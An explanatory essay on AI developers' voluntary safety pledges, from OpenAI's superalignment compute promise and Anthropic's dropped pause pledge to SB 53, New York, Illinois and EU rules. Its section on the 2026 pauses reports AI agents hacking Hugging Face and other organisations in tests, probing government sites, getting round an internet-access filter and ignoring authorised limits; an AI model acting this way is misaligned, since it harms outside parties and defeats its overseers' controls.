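In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run models, and researchers inside a company compete for it.

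Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people who knew the team's work. They said the team never came close to receiving a fifth of OpenAI's compute and that the company's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

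OpenAI appears to have broken this promise, but the wording makes that difficult to prove. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. It might mean a fifth of the compute every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or almost nothing until the last year. The percentage also applies only to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, so the amount promised doesn't grow with its supply. If a company has 100 units at that point, it promises 20 over four years. If it has 1,000 units by the final year and provides all 20 then, it keeps its promise with 2 per cent of that year's supply. OpenAI also wrote that it expected many teams to contribute to the work, so it could count compute that the disbanded team never received.

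That summer, five senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it planned to honour the commitment (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). OpenAI promised to keep allocating 20 per cent to safety research "over multiple years" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). It thus repeated its commitment publicly, but gave the senators no figures. On the most generous reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to comply, though most people who read the announcement in 2023 probably expected it to do much more, and much sooner.

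The episode also shows how a company can weaken reputational pressure. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous, some because they feared losing shares in the company. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised it. Sam Altman said the company had never enforced the clause, and OpenAI told the senators it would not enforce such agreements. But until then, the people best placed to report a breach had a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

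### The pauses of 2026

Better evidence of restraint comes from the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, and Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

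In September OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The company said it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Inference is the ordinary running of a model. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. At the end of the month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

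Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It later wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model learns by trial and error.

No court or regulator is known to have ordered any of this, and such delays put companies at a disadvantage in a race. The strongest case for crediting the pledges is the pause of 7 August. Once a model reached the critical level, the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI did roughly what a company that meant to keep that promise would have done.

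The other pauses have more obvious explanations. All of them followed security incidents, and a company whose agents have just attacked someone else's computers has good reason to stop and fix the problem, whatever its policy. The withheld release also made commercial sense, because few businesses want to buy an agent that ignores its instructions. Anthropic paused its environments about six months after dropping its pledge to pause when safeguards fell behind, so at least that pause did not depend on the pledge.

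Political pressure was growing at the same time. The FTC began its investigation that summer. On 10 August, eight days before OpenAI announced the training pause, Representative Greg Casar wrote to Altman with questions about the July incidents. OpenAI replied on 31 August. In a second letter, Casar called the reply "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs he wanted, and said that it revealed significant security errors (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Developers also faced some legal constraints, since breaking into computers is often a crime and a California statute already required large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

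The incidents best explain when the companies stopped. The pledges may have influenced how they stopped, for example by giving engineers a list of controls to restore before work resumed, but the public record does not show that.

### When breach pays

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to study when developers would keep such promises. In its model, two developers race for a large prize over many rounds. In each round, a developer can pay to work safely or cut corners, which costs nothing and makes it faster. A developer that cuts corners may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

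Before the race, the two developers can commit to working safely. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and a developer that declines can cut corners without punishment. A developer that commits and then cheats faces a sanction that slows it down. Either an outside institution imposes the sanction, or the other developer does and is somewhat slowed down as well.

An example using the model's formulas shows why the sanction matters. Developers compete for a prize of 10,000 in a race of 100 rounds and share 4 units of market income each round. Safe work costs 1 unit a round. Cutting corners makes a developer one and a half times as fast but carries a 50 per cent chance of disaster. The table gives the first developer's average payoff per round without a sanction.

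| | Rival works safely | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Works safely | 51 | 0.6 |
| Cuts corners | 76.2 | 38.5 |

If both developers work safely, each gets half the prize (50 a round) and half the market income (2), less the cost of safety (1), for a total of 51. A developer that cuts corners against a safe rival wins the whole prize in fewer rounds, which is worth 150 a round. It also takes 2.4 of the market income, but the risk of disaster halves the total to 76.2. A developer therefore earns more by breaking the promise whatever its rival does, although each would earn more if both kept it (51) than if both broke it (38.5). Against a safe rival, keeping the promise earns more only if the chance of disaster is above about two in three.

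Suppose an institution slows the cheat to the speed of safe work. The cheat and its rival then finish together and share the prize, and the cheat's payoff falls to 26, below the 51 it would have earned honestly. If the sanction slows the cheat further, it loses the race.

Han and colleagues then simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well. At low levels of risk, where the model treats cutting corners as best for the group, most developers decline to commit and openly take the risk. In much of the middle range, where safety is better for the group but each developer is tempted to cheat, the most successful developers commit, keep their word and punish those who don't. They work safely only with partners who have also committed, so outsiders cannot exploit them. When punishment harms the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive.

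"Voluntary" in the title means that joining is optional, but the sanction is not. The model therefore gives little support to the White House accord, which has no sanction and whose signatories are closer to the players in the table above. Damage to a developer's reputation might serve as the sanction, as the researchers suggest, but the Gemini and compute disputes show that this sanction is slow and uncertain.

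The model also assumes that developers can identify those who cheat. If the penalty were a fine and only one breach in four came to light, the fine in the example would have to exceed about 100 units a round, more than the cheat earns, to remove the gain from cheating. An assumption that matters even more for public policy is that the careless developer loses its winnings in a disaster but nobody else is harmed. If a disaster also harmed the public, society would want safe work in many of the cases where risk-taking is the better choice in the model.

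### What the companies would have done anyway

A developer that kept its pledge might have acted the same way without making one, so compliance alone doesn't show that the pledge had any effect. In the White House study, the companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed in September. Signing early may have changed how companies behaved, but Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that signatories report after a set period, for example six months, on what they have done and whether any of it is new.

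The clearest sign that a pledge changed developers' behavior comes from the Paris deadline. Wildeford lists frameworks that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 launched around the time of the summit. Five companies would be very unlikely to publish the same kind of document within a few weeks without the promise they had made in Seoul. A specific task with a date and an audience evidently moved them to act, though six others missed the deadline, and publishing a policy is much easier than delaying a model.

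Evidence that companies keep promises that conflict with their interests would have to come from inside the companies. Internal messages showing that managers accepted a month's delay to keep a testing promise, when no incident or investigation was under way, would be strong evidence that the pledge mattered. Comparing signatories with companies that never signed is less reliable. DeepSeek and Alibaba neither signed in Seoul nor published frameworks, but they also differ from the American signatories in their home government, their customers and how often they release model weights.

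Researchers could also study what a company does after it drops a promise to commission outside tests. If it soon stops commissioning them, while its rivals, its customers and the law stay the same, it was probably testing because of the promise. If it carries on as before, it probably had other reasons to test all along.

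## Can a developer withdraw or rewrite its pledge?

A developer that no longer wants to keep a safety promise can change the promise instead of breaking it. If it may do so whenever it likes, the promise binds it very little. Contract lawyers call a promise *illusory* if the person making it remains free not to keep it.

A policy that nobody can change is also risky, because a rule written for one generation of models may not suit the next. Anthropic's first framework required tests every three months. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it finished one round of tests three days late, and says it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The change was probably an improvement, but a company that simply found the rule inconvenient would have made the same change.

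Lawyers who think good faith only shapes existing duties can cite a right to revise the pledge as evidence that the developer never meant to be bound. Those who think a solemn declaration can bind by itself would limit how the developer could withdraw it. Consumer lawyers would ask whether customers knew of the change in time, and a lawyer for someone who relied on the old wording would argue that the change came too late.

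### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses training, and withdraws the model if interim measures fail | Anthropic promises a delay only in situations that depend on its competitors |
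| A rival skips safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, but must acknowledge the overall risk | Anthropic does not commit to meeting its industry-wide recommendations alone |
| Anthropic changes the policy | It publishes the new text before the change takes effect | It publishes the new text before or on the day the change takes effect |

Anthropic's new promises to delay apply to models that could greatly speed up AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If all its serious competitors can already make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. The policy no longer requires a delay when the race is close and even one serious competitor can't make that argument, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

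In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The federal government had done little about AI safety. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic added that if careful developers paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

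Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". A critic can also point out that the old policy already dealt with careless rivals. A footnote in version 2.2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer without equivalent safeguards passed a threshold or was about to. Anthropic conceded in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge before that situation could test it.

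Anthropic's best defense is that it changed the rule openly, with published reasons, before the rule became hard to follow. That is fairer to the public than waiting until a finished model fails the test. But it does not explain why Anthropic pledged so firmly in 2023, when anyone could have foreseen that rivals might not do the same.

In November 2026, after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In the same report, Dario Amodei called this a proactive step and not a response to a particular risk. Anthropic's policy allowed the pause, and by July the company had added that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier,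 Part 2*, described the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, it can end them whenever it chooses. The pause is some evidence that Anthropic had reasons for restraint other than its old pledge, although it was also under investigation and had just gone public.

### OpenAI's exception for rivals

Under its first framework, OpenAI could not deploy a model above a fixed risk score, whatever other developers did. With OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, the company announced an exception. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It attached four conditions:

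- It will first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed.
- It will acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
- It will assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It will still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

OpenAI presented the exception as a response to changes at the frontier of AI development. The argument for it is that withholding a model protects nobody if people can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This is more convincing for a model that duplicates an available capability than for one with different skills and flaws, which can add to the danger even when a more dangerous model is already available.

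Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this line and to OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether models could spread disinformation. The exception would be especially harmful if several companies adopted it. One reckless release would then let every other developer lower its safeguards to just above the reckless developer's and still truthfully claim to be more careful. OpenAI's third condition should prevent that, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the condition.

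Developers can also revise a policy to make it stricter. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes new monitoring and stricter isolation of models at the same time. Updating outdated rules is reasonable, but a company that changes a threshold just as its model reaches it should expect outsiders to compare the old and new texts closely.

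### Exit terms in the joint pledges

The companies that made the 2023 White House commitments said they intended them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. This implies that a company should not withdraw earlier, but "intend" is weaker than a promise to stay. The change of president in January 2025 did not meet the condition for ending the commitments, and Anthropic wrote four months later that its policy helped to satisfy them.

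It is unclear when regulation would trigger the expiry clause. A statute might cover only some of the eight commitments, such as testing but not marking AI-generated content. The clause also sets no minimum standard for the law that replaces the pledge. Suppose Congress required developers to publish a testing policy but not to test anything. A company could argue that the law covered the same issue and that its firmer promise to test had expired.

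The Seoul commitments have no end date. The signatories reserved the right to change how they meet the commitments as the science develops, and promised to publish any changes with their reasons, so a company may rewrite its framework but should do so openly. The signatories of the 2026 White House accord suggested only that legislators might one day write its steps into law, which leaves open whether the pledge would end if they did.

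### What the law requires of someone who withdraws

International law has the clearest rule. Under the last of the International Law Commission's 2006 Guiding Principles, a state cannot "arbitrarily" revoke a declaration that has created a legal obligation. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends partly on any terms in the declaration about revoking it, how far those owed the obligation have relied on it, and how far circumstances have fundamentally changed.

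In 1946 the United States accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over many disputes and promised to give six months' notice before ending that acceptance. On 6 April 1984 it announced that disputes with Central American countries were excluded, effective immediately. Nicaragua sued three days later over American support for armed rebels. The court held the United States to the six months' notice it had promised, and added that three days would not have been reasonable notice even under a declaration that set no period. Such declarations operate under a treaty, so the case is only an analogy for other promises.

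If these rules applied to companies, Anthropic could defend its February rewrite fairly well on the first factor, because version 2.2 provided for changes, which the board had to approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up. Reliance would be harder to dismiss. Amodei writes that many employees joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and a few may have had the pledge to pause in mind. Changed circumstances would help the company least, because treaty law generally requires a change the parties did not foresee, and Anthropic had foreseen careless rivals in its own footnote.

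National courts also protect people who have already acted on a promise. In *Drennan v. Star Paving* (1958), a building contractor used a paving company's price in its own bid for a school project. The contractor won the job, but the next day the paving company said it had made a mistake and refused to do the work at that price. California's Supreme Court held that the paving company could not withdraw its bid, because the contractor had relied on it, and made the company pay the extra cost of hiring someone else. The court added that the result would have been different if the bid had clearly said it was revocable. A developer would cite that remark, since most frameworks include a warning that they may change.

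The same court allowed a company to end a standing policy in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). Pacific Bell had told its managers in 1986 that it would find them other jobs if theirs were eliminated, as long as no change materially affected its business plan. In October 1991 it announced that the policy would end the following April. The court held, by four votes to three, that an employer may end such a policy even if the specified change has not happened. The employer must have kept the policy for a reasonable time, give reasonable notice and not take away benefits employees have already earned. The managers had an employment contract, which most readers of a safety framework lack, so a developer might owe those readers even less.

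The Federal Trade Commission has taken a stricter position on changes that apply retroactively. Gateway Learning, which sold the reading programme *Hooked on Phonics*, had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting the information to marketers, including the ages and sex of customers' children, and later rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. In its 2004 complaint, the FTC alleged that Gateway had deceived customers by breaking the original promise, acted unfairly by applying the new policy to information collected under the old one, and failed to give customers the notice of the change that it had promised.

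Gateway settled without admitting the allegations. It gave up the $4,608 it had earned and agreed not to apply such changes to information it had already collected unless customers opted in. No court tested the FTC's theory, but the agency has repeated it since, and in February 2024 its staff warned AI companies against quietly loosening their privacy terms.

What counts as retroactive is less obvious for a safety pledge. A family could not take back the details it gave Gateway, but a customer can often stop using a model. The closest equivalent is when a customer pays for a year's access because the developer promised outside testing, and the developer then moves the customer to an untested model.

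### An edit the day before release

Suppose the developer in the test case replaces its "we will not release" promise on Monday with "we aim to arrange outside testing where practical". On Tuesday it releases the untested model and claims it followed the policy in force that day.

Anthropic's rules on amendments would not prevent such a manoeuvre, because neither version 2.2 nor version 3.0 sets a minimum notice period. In a milder case, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its next level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under that standard. It explained that few employees could steal the model, and that users were more likely to get round its safeguards than thieves were to take it. These reasons may well be sound, but outsiders had about a week to examine them before the release.

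Monday's edit would help the developer most in a case about new customers who read the revised policy before buying. The FTC would have a better case if the sales material still mentioned outside tests, or if the developer had publicised the old promise widely and hidden the change. Its case would be strongest if customers had already paid and the developer switched them to the new model without asking.

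The hospital that spent $300,000 connecting the model to its records would not lose its claim because of the edit, since it had relied on the promise long before Monday. The developer would argue that it had the right to revise the policy. The hospital could answer that it expected revisions, but not one made overnight to avoid the promise. If the hospital's contract incorporated the safety policy "as amended from time to time", a court could use the covenant of good faith to stop the developer from amending the policy solely to avoid the promise.

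Rules about withdrawal do little to help a stranger injured by the model, who probably never read either version of the pledge. The edit might still help in a negligence case, as evidence that the developer knew about the test and chose to avoid it.

If the developer were a state bound by its declaration, Monday's edit would look arbitrary, because circumstances did not change over the weekend. A general right to revise a policy also doesn't necessarily include a right to revise it without notice.

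Suppose instead that the developer announces the change in March, explains it, lets customers leave without a penalty and releases the model in September. Most of these claims would then weaken or disappear. The hospital can negotiate for a testing clause or find another supplier. At most, it might recover money it spent before March and cannot get back. New customers know what they are buying. A court that followed *Asmus* would probably consider six months enough notice, and the three international factors would also favour the developer more.

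Six months' notice leaves the stranger no safer in September than one day's notice would. But it gives employees time to object, rivals time to reconsider their own delays, and legislators time to act, provided they notice the change. Anthropic makes changes easier to notice by keeping old versions of its policy online, several with the changes marked, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of safety goals that the company has met or altered.

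Developers have less freedom to withdraw or rewrite documents that a statute requires. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to address its legal duties, and says there that it will "continue to use and evolve" the separate Preparedness Framework as its own policy. Some American states now regulate how large developers amend the frameworks they must publish.

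## Laws that require developers to follow their own published policies

By 2025 the leading AI developers had published safety frameworks, though no law required them to. California's legislators noted this in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. The bill lets each company decide most of its framework's content but requires the company to follow it.

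The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a similar approach in 1982, which he called "enforced self-regulation". A company would draft its own safety rules, because it knows its operations better than officials do. A regulator would approve the rules, and breaking them would then be an offence. California already had a similar law before SB 53. Since 2004 it has required commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy and comply with it. Unlike Braithwaite's proposal, neither that law nor SB 53 requires a regulator to approve the policy.

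Under these laws, a developer's duty to follow its published policy comes from the statute. The source of the duty is usually the hardest question about a bare pledge. The developer's framework supplies the content of the duty, and the statute names an enforcer and sets a penalty. Nobody has to show that the developer intended to be bound, that anyone relied on the promise or that customers cared about it. Even a lawyer who thinks that good faith creates no duties can accept this, since legislation is an ordinary source of legal duties.

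### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines these as companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, counting their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

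Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework covering ten topics. Among other things, it has to describe how it:

- sets the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and tests for them;
- applies safeguards, and reviews them before deciding to release a model;
- uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
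- protects unreleased model weights from theft;
- manages the risks of using its own models internally.

The statute sets no minimum standard for any of these. A developer could satisfy the requirement to describe its use of third parties by promising in its framework an outside test of every model, or by promising outside tests "where appropriate."

The statute also defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A policy on how a chatbot should answer suicidal users therefore falls outside the statute.

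SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It helps where the FTC's case would be weakest, because it doesn't mention customers or what they buy. However, a developer accused over a speech or an essay might raise the same free speech defence as Nike.

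A large developer must publish a report on or before the day it deploys a new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Google's three-week delay in publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be hard to defend under this rule. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others for use, modification or copying, even if the developer calls it experimental. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model is exempt, but that hardly describes a free release to the public.

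Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and only against a large developer. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to count as one. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a shorter report and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no penalty for breaking either rule.

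Under the statute, a developer also may not use a contract or retaliation to stop employees who manage critical safety risks from telling the Attorney General about a violation they have reasonable cause to suspect.

### The untested model in California

Suppose the developer in the test case is large enough for SB 53 to apply and its testing promise is in the framework SB 53 requires. It failed to comply with that framework when it released the untested model. The Attorney General would not have to prove that the release misled or hurt anyone. The developer would also have had to disclose on release day that no outside evaluator took part. If it claimed that one had, it would probably violate SB 53 a second time.

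A developer that made its testing promise only in a voluntary policy would argue that SB 53 doesn't require it to follow that policy, and this may be its best defence. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their voluntary policies separate from their legal ones, and Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025.

The Attorney General could argue that a document counts as a framework, whatever the company calls it, if it meets SB 53's definition: "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". That is a good argument, but a court might still let a company designate one document as its framework. SB 53's ban on false statements is more useful here because it covers claims about managing catastrophic risk in any document.

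The meaning of a framework can also be disputed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company treated as having high cyber capability. The group thought OpenAI's framework required additional safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI denied any violation and said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. A company that drafts its own rules can, intentionally or not, word them loosely enough to allow this kind of argument.

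SB 53 does little to stop a developer from changing its framework the day before it releases a model. The developer must publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but the statute doesn't require notice before the change. On that wording, a developer could rewrite a commitment on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and justify the change weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that a company must follow the framework on its website until it posts a new one, but that argument would fail if the developer had posted the new text on Monday.

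Even if the state won, SB 53 itself would provide only a penalty. It does not expressly authorize an order to test or withdraw the model, and it does not compensate the injured stranger. California's general unfair competition law might fill part of this gap, because it lets officials ask a court to stop unlawful business practices and SB 53 leaves other remedies in place.

### New York and Illinois

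New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further by prohibiting developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. That rule would have applied even to a developer that had made no safety commitments.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had agreed on changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act into line with California's. The amendments removed the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. This gave developers more certainty, since they can read their own frameworks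 more easily than they can predict what a judge will consider unreasonable, but it left the public without a rule that applied regardless of what developers chose to promise.

New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the official text of the act's main section, repeats California's duty to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the ten topics, so a vague framework may be harder to defend in New York. The bill that rewrote the act, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. California's statute has no equivalent rulemaking office for frameworks.

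Illinois became the third state to adopt this model when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) highlights the law's requirement that developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. Their support suggests they considered a duty to follow their own frameworks acceptable, and perhaps wanted their rivals to have the same duty.

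| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow the framework begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
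| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its duty to follow a framework does not start until 2028. The ban on false statements about compliance has no separate start date, so for a year a developer in Illinois may not mislead the public about following its framework, although Illinois law does not yet require it to follow one.

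In the test case, New York's act would give much the same result as California's if the model were developed, deployed or operating in New York. Once the duties in the Illinois act begin, the auditor would have to report any material deviation from that act's requirements, including the duty to comply with the framework. Releasing an untested model should count as a material deviation. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

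But the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and does not test the model. Since the audit is annual, its report might appear many months after the release. New York and Illinois both state expressly that their acts create no private right to sue, so the hospital and the injured stranger would still need a claim under other law.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act relies less on companies' own promises. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These duties apply to new models from August 2025, whether or not the provider has signed a voluntary commitment.

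The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet the EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the act. A company that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised European standard must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

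The safety chapter requires signatories to write and implement a framework, much as SB 53 does, but it also specifies what the framework must achieve. It calls for independent outside evaluators as well as internal tests. Outside evaluators are not required if the model is demonstrably about as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

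If the developer in the test case had signed the code, it would therefore have to fit one of those exceptions or show that it met the act's duties in some other way. If it hadn't signed, it would not have to follow the code's rule on outside tests, but it would still have to convince the Commission that its own evaluations were adequate. A developer that withdrew from the code would still have duties under the act, whereas a company that withdraws from any American pledge is left with no comparable duties.

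Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled, a remedy that the American state laws lack. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the act, the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. These powers are too recent for a disputed fine to have gone through the courts.

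The European rules don't compensate injured third parties. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the European Commission about its provider, but they cannot force the Commission to act. The rules also don't make every sentence of a company's policy binding, and a promise that goes well beyond the AI Act and the code of practice may remain voluntary.

### Will developers promise less?

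The main objection to the American technique is that it penalises a company for breaking a strong promise but not for making a weak one. A lawyer reviewing a framework under SB 53 has good reason to change "we will not release" to "we aim to test". If the developer in the test case had written the weaker sentence, it could have released the same model without violating the statute.

The privacy law of 2004 is not an encouraging precedent. Most large websites now have a privacy policy, but many reserve broad rights for the company and promise users little. But a developer that weakens its safety framework has to publish the new text and its reasons, where employees, customers and legislators can read them. SB 53's penalties are also too small on their own to give developers much reason to weaken their frameworks, though a company might fear the publicity of a lawsuit more than the fine.

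The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, the year before SB 53 took effect, so there are plenty of earlier policies to compare with later ones. The most striking change since then has been Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge, less than eight weeks after the statute took effect.

The timing fits the objection, but Anthropic gave other reasons. It had already published a separate document for SB 53, so it had less legal reason to weaken its voluntary policy. OpenAI had loosened its own policy in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the bill, by adding an exception for when rivals are careless.

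The separate compliance documents are better evidence that the law changed how companies write their policies. They let a developer keep an ambitious policy for the public and a more cautious one for the Attorney General. This is less harmful than abandoning the ambitious policy, but it means the statute may not cover the stronger promise.

A fair test of the objection would compare the compliance documents, sentence by sentence, with the same companies' frameworks from early 2025. Stelling and colleagues' grading method would suit this because it gives firmer wording higher scores. If scores fell for companies under SB 53 but not for similar companies outside it, that would support the objection. Without such a comparison, the objection is plausible but largely unproven. An obvious answer to it is to set minimum content by law, as the EU has done.

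### The federal threat to state laws

A federal statute could override all three state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money.

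An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the main federal attempts to override state laws have been an order, a legislative framework and a proposed FTC statement, none of which is a statute. The FTC argued that a law like Colorado's AI Act is implicitly pre-empted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to pre-empt state law.

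xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's act in court, but the state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026 before any judge ruled, so the lawsuits set no precedent for or against SB 53. Political pressure has also helped stop a bill without a lawsuit. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

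In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed pre-empting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote the failed bill, later objected to a three-year provision because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

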